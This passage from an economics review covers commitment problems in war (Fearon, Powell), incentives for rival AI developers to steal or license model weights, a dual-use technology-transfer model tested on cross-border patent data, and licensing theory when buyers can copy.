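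Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, extend the model over an indefinite horizon. Two groups contest a country's oil-bearing land, and the country trades with the rest of the world. Open conflict is always a possible equilibrium. As the groups become more patient, open conflict is more likely to be the only equilibrium, even when both would be better off settling. A settlement that benefits both groups can still fail if one of them would gain by changing its arming and then refusing to settle.

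These economists openly assume that the winner controls the land for ever. They have in mind a defeat that cripples the loser's organisation and perhaps its will to fight. They acknowledge that if the loser could fight again, conflict might raise later arming costs and lose its appeal. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) makes elimination a choice by letting states invest in a technology for eliminating their rival.

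### Which promise the parties cannot keep

In the two-period case, both parties would be better off if they could settle and promise not to arm again. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made such problems central to the study of war. He argued that because fighting is costly, both sides would nearly always prefer some division to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they missed that better deal, and not only that a state expected to gain or that no world government stopped it.

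Fearon considers three explanations. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. The second is commitment problems. The third is indivisibility, which Fearon finds less convincing because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

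Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces the three explanations to two by treating indivisibility as a commitment problem. The parties could draw lots for an indivisible prize at the same odds as a war. With even odds, a prize of 200 and *s* = 0.85, the draw is worth 100 to each side and the war only 85. But the loser of the draw still has its arms and might fight anyway, and neither side can commit in advance to accepting the result.

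Powell also doubts that private information can explain every war. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's capabilities and resolve quite well, yet many of these wars continue. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Powell's main result concerns shifts in power. Suppose a weak party expects to be strong next year. It would like to keep its stronger rival from attacking by giving it a large share now and promising it more later. But once it is strong, it cannot keep a promise to accept less than it could get by force. Its rival knows this and may attack while it still has the advantage. As Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

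For example, suppose two parties share 100 a year forever, and a fight would destroy 15% of every year's income and give the winner the rest. One party has a 70% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 40% chance from next year on. At *d* = 0.9, the whole stream of income is worth 1,000, and the declining party can expect 0.7 × 850 = 595 from fighting now. Its rival can offer it all of this year's 100 and a share of later income. But from next year the rival could expect 0.6 × 850 = 510 from fighting, so it can credibly promise only the remaining 490, which is worth 441 today. The best offer is therefore 541, which is less than 595, so the declining party attacks.

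At *d* = 0.5, the same two parties would settle. The income stream is worth only 200, and the rival can credibly offer 149, which is more than the 119 that fighting now is worth. This year's payment is enough for an impatient party because it gives less weight than a patient one to the later years, when it will be weak.

In general, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the parties would save by not fighting. For very patient parties in this example, the odds must change by more than (1 − *s*)/*s*. A shift of 18 percentage points is enough if fighting destroys 15% of the income, but no shift is large enough if it destroys half or more.

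Powell shows that the same condition covers two other cases that Fearon discussed separately. In one, whoever strikes first has an advantage. For example, two gunslingers may each prefer living in peace to risking a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A party that stops to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power.

In the other case, the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. One of its main reasons was fear that he would use them to press for more. War followed, though both sides had clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon later showed that a party may give way step by step without fighting, provided each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes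 a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds abruptly. Powell adds that if fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, the jump in the odds has to be fairly large to make war certain.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, neither side can promise to stop arming. No party is rising or declining, and the second-period division would be equal. Powell describes a similar problem, in which a state compares the burden of deterring its rival forever with the expected burden of trying to eliminate it. He thinks President Eisenhower weighed such a choice in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state about the burden of deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

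Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory of shifting power is incomplete because it doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If both parties survive the war, the stronger one still can't bind itself to an agreement. The example above hides this difficulty by assuming that one fight settles the division permanently.

### How far the arguments apply to AI

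An AI lead may compound, because a developer can use its current models to help build the next ones. A laggard that takes such a model can sell it and also use it to speed up its own research. This corresponds to a high value of *g* in the illustration. If a unit of capability taken today yields three more tomorrow and *d* = 0.5, each side arms with 125 instead of 50. Both sides have equal reason to spend more, the leader on protection and the laggard on theft.

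Some stolen capabilities lose value instead. If newer models soon overtake a copied one, it may yield little tomorrow, and arming falls back towards 50. Training methods probably last longer than weights, because a developer can build them into every later model. The compounding argument should therefore be strongest for methods and for models good at AI research, though any value of *g* for AI would be a guess.

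Patience also varies. A company that will run out of money in a year has little use for gains in five years. A government that expects AI to determine its military position for decades should have a much higher *d*, so it may put more effort into theft than the company does, even if it gains less from the theft this year.

The argument about eliminating a rival fits theft badly, because the two-period condition compares settlement with a fight that removes the loser, and copying a model removes nobody. Theft destroys little, so *s* would be close to 1, but the condition still doesn't show that patient rivals will always steal. A leader that discovers a theft will probably spend more on security afterwards, and the thief, even if it gained from the theft, will still have to pay for arming.

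The contest might end if sabotage put a rival's data centres out of use for years, or if one side gained a lead large enough to disable its rivals' systems at will. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's explanations to this kind of conflict and claims that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The same reasoning supports a risk of war more strongly than a risk of theft, because a successful attack could change the two sides' relative positions for much longer than theft could.

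Shifting power could also encourage theft. If the leader's advantage is growing, the laggard is the declining party. The leader might offer it cheap access in future years in return for not stealing now. But once the gap has widened, the leader would have little reason to keep the price low, and theft might be harder, so the laggard may prefer to steal now.

Transferring weights creates the opposite problem, similar to the one the Finns faced. The laggard becomes stronger as soon as it has the file, and it can't commit not to use that strength to compete or to demand more. Hosted access can expand in small steps, so it need not change the parties' positions abruptly.

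Yet the laggard may want an abrupt and irreversible change. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals for one's territorial gains this way. Similarly, a leader might hand over enough capability now that the laggard no longer fears the terms it will face later. Access that the leader can cut off would not remove that fear, because the laggard would be relying on another promise.

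Inequality between the two sides can also prevent a deal, even if their strength doesn't change over time. In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019), each side first invests in its ability to fight, for example by hiring lawyers, and pays further costs only if there is a conflict. If the two are similar, both prefer to bargain. If one is much stronger, conflict discourages the weaker side from investing, so the stronger side wins more often.

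Suppose, in their formulas, that the prize is 200, all costs are equal, and total fighting effort is the square root of up-front investment multiplied by later effort. If one side has a threefold advantage at equal effort, it nets about 131 from bargaining and 146 from conflict. The weaker side nets about 31 from bargaining and almost nothing from conflict. A leader with excellent security and a large legal budget might likewise do better by fighting a laggard than by negotiating a licence under the threat of a fight.

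### When repeated dealings should prevent theft

Tit-for-tat is most likely to work when both parties can still retaliate after a breach. If the first breach in the yearly game eliminates the victim, the aggressor takes 200 a year forever instead of 100, and no amount of patience will restrain it. Fearon makes this point about the gunslingers, who can't retaliate once they are dead. The victim of AI theft normally survives, so theft is a better candidate for this sort of cooperation than sabotage.

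Keeping the peace also depends on how quickly the victim notices a breach. If a thief could enjoy the full 200 for two years before anyone found out, the parties would need a *d* of about 0.82 instead of 0.67. With a four-year delay, they would need about 0.90.

Cooperation also requires both developers to expect to go on dealing with each other. If both know which round will be the last, neither can punish a breach in that round, so both will commit one. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. An AI developer that expects the race to end with one side permanently ahead might reason this way, even if nobody knows the exact date. Cooperation is more likely if the developers expect to be rivals, and perhaps each other's customers, for many years.

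Finally, each side must be able to take away something the other values. Two developers that both have secrets worth stealing can threaten to steal in return. A leader with nothing to gain from copying the laggard can't credibly make that threat, but it can cut off the laggard's access to its models. This will deter the laggard only if continued access is worth more to it than what it could steal.

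## A model of technology transfer between rivals and its test on patent data

In the bargaining models so far, rivals divide goods, land or income, but neither can share its technology with the other. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) analyses that choice for two countries that may later come into conflict over what they produce. American restrictions on technology sales to China and Russia motivated the paper, not AI in particular, but a leader in AI faces the same question of whether it would gain or lose by letting a rival catch up.

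### How the model works

The technology is dual-use and makes a country equally better at producing goods and arms. The leader keeps all its know-how after a transfer. Each country has one unit of labour. The leader can turn its unit into one unit of goods, one unit of arms or any mixture of the two, while the laggard gets only *a* units from the same labour. If *a* is 0.25, the laggard is a quarter as productive as the leader.

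The game has two stages. The leader begins by offering or withholding its technology, and the laggard accepts or refuses. A transfer takes place only if both agree. Each country then divides its resources between goods and arms. After that, peace holds with probability σ, in which case each country consumes its own goods and the arms turn out to be useless. Otherwise there is a conflict over all the goods, and each country's share of the goods equals its share of the arms. (This is the contest success function with *m* = 1. Conflict destroys nothing, so *s* = 1.) Each country's expected payoff is

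$$U_i = \sigma X_i + (1-\sigma)\,\frac{G_i}{G_1+G_2}\,(X_1+X_2)$$

where $X_i$ is its output of goods and $G_i$ its arming. The division after a conflict could represent a settlement as well as a fight.

If peace were certain, neither country would arm. The laggard would want the technology, and the leader would lose nothing by giving it away. The leader therefore objects only because conflict is possible. Its objections are easiest to see when conflict is certain (σ = 0), which is the case in the examples below unless otherwise noted.

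### Why helping a weak rival costs the leader

Each country wants to arm with a quarter of the two countries' combined resources, which is (1 + *a*)/4. A laggard with *a* below 1/3 doesn't have that much, so it puts everything into arms and produces no goods at all. The leader's payoff is then

$$U_1 = \left(\sqrt{1+a}-\sqrt{a}\right)^2$$

and above *a* = 1/3 it is (1 + *a*)/4.

| Laggard's productivity (*a*) | Leader's arming | Laggard's arming | Joint output | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
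|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Against a laggard with almost no resources, the leader needs hardly any arms and keeps nearly everything it makes, so its payoff is close to 1. As the laggard improves, it spends every extra unit on arms. The leader responds by arming more and producing less, and its payoff falls to 1/3.

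Beyond that point, the laggard has enough arms and starts to produce goods. If its productivity rises by 0.04, each country increases its arms by 0.01. The laggard produces 0.03 more goods and the leader 0.01 fewer, so joint output rises by 0.02, which they share equally. The leader's payoff recovers, but only to 1/2.

A complete transfer, which raises *a* to 1, makes both countries arm more, wherever the laggard started, and also increases joint output. Starting from *a* = 0.125, total arming rises from 0.375 to 1 and output rises from 0.75 to 1. Both can rise because the countries' combined resources grow from 1.125 to 2. A small upgrade, however, can reduce joint output. Raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers it from 0.82 to 0.71, because the laggard puts the whole improvement into arms.

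### The low-technology trap

The leader gets 0.5 after a transfer. It does better without one if *a* is below 1/8, so it refuses the laggards that are furthest behind and shares with the rest. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap". The laggard always wants the technology, but the leader withholds it because it wants a weak laggard to stay weak. A laggard at *a* = 1/3 is already as well armed as the leader, so the leader can only gain by making it more productive.

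The trap shrinks as peace becomes more likely. The leader refuses only when *a* is below about 0.05 if peace holds with probability 0.5, and only when *a* is below about 0.009 if that probability is 0.9.

The trap is larger when a laggard lacks the skills or equipment to use everything it receives. Camacho and colleagues model this by assuming that a transfer raises the laggard to a fraction λ of the leader's productivity. If λ is 0.6, the leader gets only 0.4 after a transfer and refuses to transfer to any laggard below *a* = 0.225. If λ is 1/3 or less, it refuses every laggard. In AI, a laggard without enough chips to run a model, or engineers to adapt it, would have a low λ.

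A laggard in the trap may also oppose better security, because it lives by taking the leader's goods. Suppose *a* = 0.1, so that the laggard gets 0.23 when conflict is certain. If the chance of peace rose to 0.5 and nothing else changed, its payoff would fall to 0.18. But the leader would now be willing to share its technology, since a transfer would raise its own payoff from 0.68 to 0.75. The laggard would get 0.75 as well. A laggard that would reject a security agreement by itself might therefore accept one that came with technology. (Camacho and colleagues treat σ as fixed, so this package is a calculation from their formulas and not one of their results.)

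It isn't obvious what value of *a* would describe a rival in AI. In the paper, productivity depends on a country's infrastructure, education, health care and institutions, and no single AI model would make a poor country as productive as a rich one. China produces a lot besides arms, so the basic model implies that the United States should want to share technology with it.

In an extension that fits American policy better, Camacho and colleagues suppose that each country also needs an input in fixed supply to make goods, so extra labour adds less and less output. If 1% more labour adds only 0.4% more goods, every improvement in the laggard's technology makes the leader worse off, however small the gap between them. The leader's payoff falls from 1 against a helpless laggard to about 0.61 against an equal. The laggard now produces some goods at every level of technology, but it uses a large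 part of each improvement for arms.

The leader never offers a complete transfer if the laggard has less than a third of the leader's labour, because the laggard would still spend everything on arms afterwards. If the laggard has more than three times the leader's labour, the leader always offers one.

Even the extended model omits the income from being the only seller, an obvious reason to withhold AI. In the model, the leader cares only about the goods it consumes, not about being ahead.

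### Could the laggard pay for the technology?

Refusal can leave both countries worse off than a sale would. At *a* = 0.01, the leader gets about 0.82 and the laggard about 0.09 without a transfer, and each gets 0.5 with one. The laggard gains 0.41 and the leader loses 0.32, so any fee between those amounts would benefit both. Camacho and colleagues don't include a fee. The calculation here uses their formulas and assumes that the laggard pays after the countries have divided the goods, so that the fee doesn't change how much they arm.

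If a laggard in the trap can absorb the technology completely, some fee will always benefit both sides, because a complete transfer always raises joint output. If absorption is incomplete, there may be no joint gain to share. At *a* = 0.01, the two payoffs add up to 0.91 before the transfer and (1 + λ)/2 after it, so a fee can benefit both sides only if λ is above about 0.82.

The leader would have trouble collecting the fee. The laggard's income without the technology is only 0.09, so it can't pay 0.32 in advance. It would have to pay from what it earns with the technology, and by then it is as well armed as the leader. It keeps 0.5 if it breaks its promise and at most 0.18 if it pays. With no court to enforce the debt, the leader should expect default and refuse to sell. This is a commitment problem like those that can lead to war. A bank or a friendly government could advance the money,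 but it would have the same trouble getting the laggard to repay.

A laggard at *a* = 0.1 would need to pay only about 0.04 to compensate the leader, which it might have in savings. But the leader could take the money and keep the technology.

Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society* gives a simple example of why such promises fail under anarchy. Two producers first decide how much to spend on production, protection and predation. Each then decides whether to challenge the other's claim to its own output. Because a challenge at that stage requires no further spending and gains the challenger something, both challenge, even though this destroys some of the output and neither has private information. A leader's claim to a future fee is no more secure than these producers' claims to their own output.

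The problem is worst for a transfer that the leader can't reverse, such as a copy of model weights. With hosted access, the laggard could pay over time, and neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. The model doesn't cover hosted access because it assumes a single, permanent transfer.

A laggard can also offer market access instead of money. *Divide and Conquer* (Minnich 2026) examines firms that trade technology for access to a country's market. As an industry gains more firms and their market shares become less even, the weaker firms have strong incentives to make such deals. This is a problem for a leader that wants to withhold its technology. Camacho and colleagues assume a single leader that alone decides whether to share its technology, but a government may have to restrain several companies, and the third-place company may be more eager to sell than the first.

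### When the technology has only civilian uses

The leader's reluctance depends on the technology's military value. An earlier version of the study, *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022), also analyses technology that helps a country produce goods but not arms. The leader is always willing to share this kind of technology, but the laggard may refuse it because, as in the production game, a party arms less when it becomes better at producing goods.

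For example, suppose peace holds with probability 0.45, and the laggard is as good as the leader at making arms but only 2% as productive at making goods. By the formulas in the 2022 version, the laggard puts everything into arms and gets a payoff of 0.50. The leader puts only 0.05 into arms, because matching such a specialised rival would take too many resources. If a transfer raised the laggard's civilian productivity to 20% of the leader's, the laggard would cut its arming from 1 to 0.53 and the leader would triple its own to 0.16. The laggard would produce more goods but lose more of the contest, and its payoff would fall to 0.44, so it would refuse the transfer.

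The same laggard would accept a transfer that took it above about 43% of the leader's productivity, and a complete transfer would give it 0.725. The laggard therefore refuses only if it can absorb a limited part of the technology and the gap is large. The chance of peace must also be above zero but below about 0.71. Since the leader gains from the transfer, it has reason to provide engineers or training with the technology until the laggard will accept it. Camacho and colleagues add that a gift of resources from the leader can sometimes end the refusal and leave both countries better off.

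Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, showed that a laggard may turn down even technology that is free to everyone if property is insecure enough. Basu and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Public Provision of Security in an Insecure Property Rights Environment*, set out the argument step by step. Two parties each choose a production technology, then divide their resources between immediate consumption, production and appropriation, and later contest everything they have produced. If *m* = 1 and one party adopts a technology that is 50% more productive, its share of the output falls from a half to about 45%, because it now puts fewer resources into appropriation than its rival. The party that adopts alone consumes less than its rival both before and after the contest. Gonzalez proved that the two parties never both adopt the best technology when the technologies differ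 only slightly.

Basu and Bhattacharya give the example of fishermen in Congo who refused a new type of net that was free. They then add to the model a government that taxes both parties and hires a guard to make appropriation less effective. With the guard, both parties can be willing to adopt the best technology.

Technology with only military uses is the simplest case. Transferring it would better arm the laggard, which could then take a larger share of output, but it would not increase that output. The laggard therefore always wants the technology, the leader always refuses, and no fee could make both countries better off.

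General-purpose AI models are closest to the dual-use case, since a model that writes commercial software can also help write intrusion tools. A leader might make a transfer more like the civilian case by keeping the model on its own computers and blocking requests with military uses. If the blocking worked, the leader would have less to fear from a weak rival, though the rival could still use its extra income to buy arms.

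### What the patent data show

Camacho and colleagues test two predictions in the 2025 paper. If a leader and a laggard are in conflict, less technology should pass between them when the gap is larger, and more when the laggard is better able to absorb it. They measure transfer by cross-border patents, which inventors in one country seek in another. Their sample has 62,176 observations from 1995 to 2018, each for one pair of countries in one direction in one year.

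The economists use sanctions as a proxy for conflict. They also tried a list of strategic rivalries and a database of military disputes, but these gave only 75 and fewer than 30 useful observations, respectively. They count a country as a leader if it is in the upper half of the world distribution of patents and as a laggard if it is in the lower half. They measure the gap as the logarithm of the difference between the two countries' patent counts, and the laggard's ability to absorb technology as the logarithm of its own patent count.

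They estimate the relationship by Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which suits counts and can include the many pairs of countries with no patents. They control for trade agreements, two patent treaties, anything that affects all of a country's incoming or outgoing patents in a given year, and anything about a pair that stays the same over time. The estimates therefore come from changes within each pair over time.

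| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions between the countries | −0.029 (0.034) | 3% fewer patents, not distinguishable from zero |
| Flow from a leader to a laggard | −0.289 (0.146) | 25% fewer patents |
| Gap, for leader-to-laggard flows under sanctions | −0.096 (0.018) | 6% fewer patents if the gap doubles |
| Laggard's absorption, for the same flows | 0.232 (0.045) | 17% more patents if the laggard's own count doubles |

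The last two rows support the predictions, and the results hold under most of the alternatives that Camacho and colleagues try. With trade sanctions alone as the proxy for conflict, the coefficients are −0.097 for the gap and 0.157 for absorption. Both keep their signs and remain statistically significant when they count the types of sanction in force, rank countries by domestic patents only, or treat only the top ten inventing countries as leaders. The results are weakest when they compare the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter. The gap coefficient then shrinks to −0.050 and is only weakly significant, and the absorption coefficient is no longer distinguishable from zero.

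The gap estimate also depends on whether the equation includes absorption. Without absorption, the estimate is −0.012, an eighth of its size when absorption is included. This is a reason for caution, because both measures come from patent counts and the data may not separate them well.

The estimates link sanctions to fewer transfers in some cases and more in others. For a leader with 10,000 more patents than a laggard, the coefficients, taken literally, imply that sanctions are associated with about 32% fewer patents if the laggard has 10 patents of its own, but about 17% more if it has 100.

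Perhaps the most serious limitation for AI is that China counts as a leader, because it is one of the top ten inventing countries, alongside the United States. The estimates for leaders and laggards therefore come from transfers to countries with far fewer patents, and don't describe the US-Chinese rivalry that prompted the study.

The test also barely examines the model's mechanism. It includes no data on arming, so it can't show that fear of a better-armed rival reduces transfers. The patent data also don't separate dual-use from civilian technology. Camacho and colleagues argue that this matters little, because large gaps and poor absorption discourage both kinds of transfer. But the leader refuses in one case and the laggard in the other, and a low patent count doesn't show which of them refused.

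Other research also finds that political rivalry and technology flows are related. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that technology flows between countries are far more sensitive to geopolitical distance than trade in goods is. The effect is larger where intellectual property rights are weak, and it grew after 2017, near the end of the patent sample. *Geopolitical Rivalry Reshapes Global Innovation Networks* (Koski 2026) studies collaboration between inventors. In some firms, inventors from rival blocs were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to collaborate when geopolitical fragmentation was greater, a drop of roughly a quarter of the average level. The effects were broadest among Chinese firms.

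### Secret models and missing theft

A patent is an odd stand-in for a frontier AI model because an inventor has to publish the invention to get one, while developers keep the weights and training methods of their best models secret. A transfer of either could take place without a patent, and a developer's refusal to sell wouldn't appear in the data either. A patent also gives its holder the right to stop others from using the invention, so a company that patents in a rival's country may be trying to protect its sales there, not to help local firms catch up.

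Sanctions are a similarly rough measure of conflict. Governments impose them for many reasons, including human rights abuses, and two countries can be serious rivals in AI without imposing any. Sanctions can also block technology sales directly, so a fall in patents may reflect the legal restriction rather than a company's judgement that a sale would be dangerous.

For AI, the model's largest omission is theft of the technology. The laggard can fight for the leader's goods but cannot take the know-how that produced them. If the leader refuses to transfer that know-how, the laggard stays at its original productivity, and the leader can count on the 0.82 it gets against a rival with *a* = 0.01. An AI developer that refuses to sell has no such guarantee, because its rival may copy its AI model anyway.

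## Models of licensing when the buyer could copy instead

Most economists who study licensing start from the assumption that knowledge is easy to copy, and ask how anyone can sell it.

### Arrow's disclosure problem

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have "acquired it without cost". A seller who lets a buyer inspect land still owns it if the sale falls through, but a developer that explains a better training method to a rival's engineers has given the method away. If the developer explains nothing, the rival has no reason to believe the method works. The rival could offer the average value of similar past methods, but the owner of an unusually good method would probably refuse.

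Arrow described two further difficulties, which remain even if the buyer knows exactly what it is getting. A single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. And anyone who uses information productively reveals at least part of it, even if the law protects it. For example, if tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, another inventor may benefit by examining chemically related metals. Similarly, a developer that shows what its model can do also shows rivals that the result is possible.

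*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models how much a seller loses when buyers can resell information. Suppose the information is worth 1 to each of two buyers. If they couldn't resell it, the seller would get 0.5 from each. But once one buyer has the information, that buyer competes with the seller to supply the other, and the price falls almost to zero if the parties meet often. Each buyer would therefore rather wait and be second, so neither will pay much to be first. The seller can refuse to deal with the second buyer until the first has paid 0.5, but it can do this only once, however many buyers there are.

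The remedy is for the seller to collect payment before releasing any information. The seller offers all the buyers but one tokens that have no value in themselves. A buyer with a token can wait and get the information almost free, while the buyer without one has to pay 0.5 for it. Each token is therefore worth about 0.5, and the seller earns as much as if resale were impossible.

For AI, resale matters most when a licence includes a copy of the model weights, because a customer with hosted access has no copy to sell. A thief who copies the weights could also resell them, so the leader could lose licence income from other buyers as well as from the thief.

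### How a seller without property rights can collect a payment

*Expropriation and inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) showed that an inventor can fully reveal an invention before being paid and still make money. The inventor shows it to one of two competing firms. That firm could use it without paying, but the inventor could then sell it to the other firm.

Suppose an invention earns a firm 100 if no other firm has it, and earns each firm 30 if two firms have it. If the first firm to have it pays the inventor nothing, the inventor can sell it to a second firm for close to 30, and the first firm earns only 30. If the first firm instead pays the inventor about 30 not to sell, it keeps about 70.

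*Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) restates the conditions for this model, which it calls the "blackmail" model. The two firms must compete, and having the invention alone must be worth much more than sharing it. The parties must also be able to write contracts that depend on the firms' profits, because the second firm hasn't seen the invention and can't tell a real inventor from a fraud, so it will promise only a payment that is conditional on the profits appearing. The threat must be credible, and it is, because the inventor earns money by carrying it out. The inventor needs hardly any wealth and no patent.

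An AI leader fits the inventor's role badly because it usually sells in the same market as the thief. It could threaten to supply the thief's competitors, but they would compete with the leader too. If the leader earns 60 while sharing the market with the thief and would earn 40 if a third seller entered, it will carry out the threat only if the third seller pays more than 20 for the technology. The model better fits an engineer who leaves with an unreported discovery and has no product to protect.

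A seller can also reveal only part of what it knows. In Anton and Yao (2002), *The Sale of Ideas*, the seller makes some of its know-how public to convince two firms that it has more, and they bid for the rest. The seller also puts up a bond, which it loses unless the winning firm ends up as the only one with a successful product.

Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of developing a product on its own, the seller's full know-how would raise that chance to 60%, and the product earns 100 if only one firm succeeds. By the economists' formulas, a seller with a bond of 10 has to give away enough know-how to raise both firms' chances to 40%, and earns 20 from selling the rest. With a bond of 5, it has to raise them to 50% and earns 10. With no bond, it gives everything away and earns nothing. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, also find that a seller can do best by giving some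 information away and selling the rest in small pieces. The seller still gets only part of the information's value unless a third party helps with the sale.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) observes that Arrow's problem would disappear if buyers could inspect information and then forget it when they decided not to buy. Software can do this, although people can't. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller each send an AI agent into sealed computer hardware. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the buyer's agent evaluates it and bargains within a fixed budget. If they agree, the hardware releases the payment and the invention together. Otherwise it deletes the session. For example, if an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 to the seller alone, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the buyer pays 70. Without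 the hardware, the seller would reveal nothing and get only 40.

The companies that provide the hardware could steal the secret, so the proposal divides it among several of them. If each has a 50% chance of leaving evidence of a breach, a single provider has reason to steal any secret worth more than the penalty it would face. If three providers would have to collude, they have reason to steal only a secret worth more than 21 times the penalty each would face. Frontier model weights might be worth more than that, particularly if a provider's own government wanted them and would shield the provider from punishment. The hardware protects the secret only until the sale, after which the buyer can copy and resell it.

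### Licensing to discourage a rival's own research

In Gallini (1984), *Deterrence by market sharing*, a leader may want to license because its rival would otherwise develop a substitute. The leader gives up part of today's market so that the rival has less reason to innovate.

For example, suppose a leader earns 100 as the only seller. A rival can spend 15 on research with a 50% chance of success, after which each would earn 40. Without a licence, the leader expects 70 and the rival expects 5. With a licence, each earns 40 before the fee and the rival has no reason to do the research. The leader will accept a fee of 30 or more and the rival will pay up to 35, so they can agree. Their joint gain comes from avoiding research that would only duplicate what the leader already has, which Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, identify as one of the two main reasons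 to license. (The other is to replace inefficient production methods.)

Copying changes this calculation because it is usually cheaper than research. If the rival could steal the technology for 5 with the same 50% chance of success, it would expect 15 from theft and pay at most 25 for a licence. The leader would still want 30, so there would be no deal. If theft still cost 5 but succeeded nine times in ten, the leader would expect only 46 without a licence. It would then accept a fee of 6, and the rival would pay up to 9. *Innovation, Licensing and Coopetition Under Imperfect Appropriation Regime and Market Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion about an entrant with a cheaper production process. The entrant may prefer to keep the process to itself if it can drive its rival out of the market, but it may do better by licensing the process if the rival will survive and can imitate much of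 it anyway.

Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Voluntary Technology Sharing to Rivals*, find that a firm may gain by helping a rival launch a new product. The rival then has to avoid taking sales from its own existing product, which can make it compete less fiercely on price.

The deterrence argument is weaker if a licence helps the rival to develop the next technology. Choi (1995), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, notes that Gallini's result depends on assuming that a firm's current technology doesn't affect its ability to innovate. Suppose instead that the next product is worth 200, and that a licence gives the rival a 25% chance of developing it first. The leader then loses 50 on average by licensing. A deal is still possible, because the rival gains the same 50 and could pay the leader for it.

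Choi thinks the real obstacle is that no contract can fully specify the knowledge the leader must hand over. Once paid a lump sum, the leader would rather deliver an older technology and keep its advantage. The rival expects this and pays only for the older technology. Royalties help because the rival produces more with the best technology, which earns the leader more. The parties can also agree to a "grant-back" clause, which obliges the rival to share any improvements. The problem is smaller for AI weights than for training methods, since a buyer can check whether the file it receives performs as well as the model it tried, though it can't easily tell whether the leader has a better model it hasn't disclosed.

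### Know-how and gradual transfer

A technology often depends on know-how that is hard to write down, which makes a contract harder to draft but can also help the seller get paid. *Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (Arora, 1995) shows that simple contracts can transfer know-how if the seller bundles it with patent rights that make it more valuable. Suppose the know-how is worth 40 to the buyer on its own and 100 with the patent rights. After learning everything the seller's engineers can teach, the buyer would still pay up to 60 for the rights, so the seller can withhold them until the buyer pays the last instalment.

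A seller can withhold more than patents. Arora's later work, *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, considers other inputs whose sale is easier to enforce. His Indian data imply that bundling these inputs with know-how may make know-how contracts more efficient. An AI leader might similarly bundle training methods with chips, updates or computing time. Bundling could matter most for sales abroad, where patent law may not be enough. The legal scholar Peter Lee (2023) argues that making patents stronger or weaker would not be enough to move many technologies between countries, because the technical knowledge also has to move.

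The seller can also keep something back by transferring the technology slowly. Suppose a technology will be useful for two years and earns its user 100 a year, or 50 if the user has only half of it. The buyer has no savings, and no court will make it pay. If the seller transfers everything at once, the buyer earns 100 in the first year and has no reason to pay. If the seller transfers half, the buyer earns 50 in the first year and will pay all of it for the other half, which adds 50 to its income in the second. The seller collects 50, but the delay reduces first-year output by 50. If the seller transferred nothing in the first year, the buyer would have no money to pay with.

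*On the Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Vettas, Kourandi and Sachtachtinskagia, 2021) models a company that needs a local firm to reach a foreign market. The company transfers technology that lowers the local firm's costs over two periods, but the local firm can leave after the first and compete with whichever firm the company supplies next. To make leaving less attractive, the company usually transfers less in the first period than it would to a subsidiary. If it cares little about the future, or if fast transfer is especially useful because adopting technology is costly, it may transfer more and pay the partner to stay. Competition from other local firms helps the company but doesn't solve the problem, because the partner has a head start over them.

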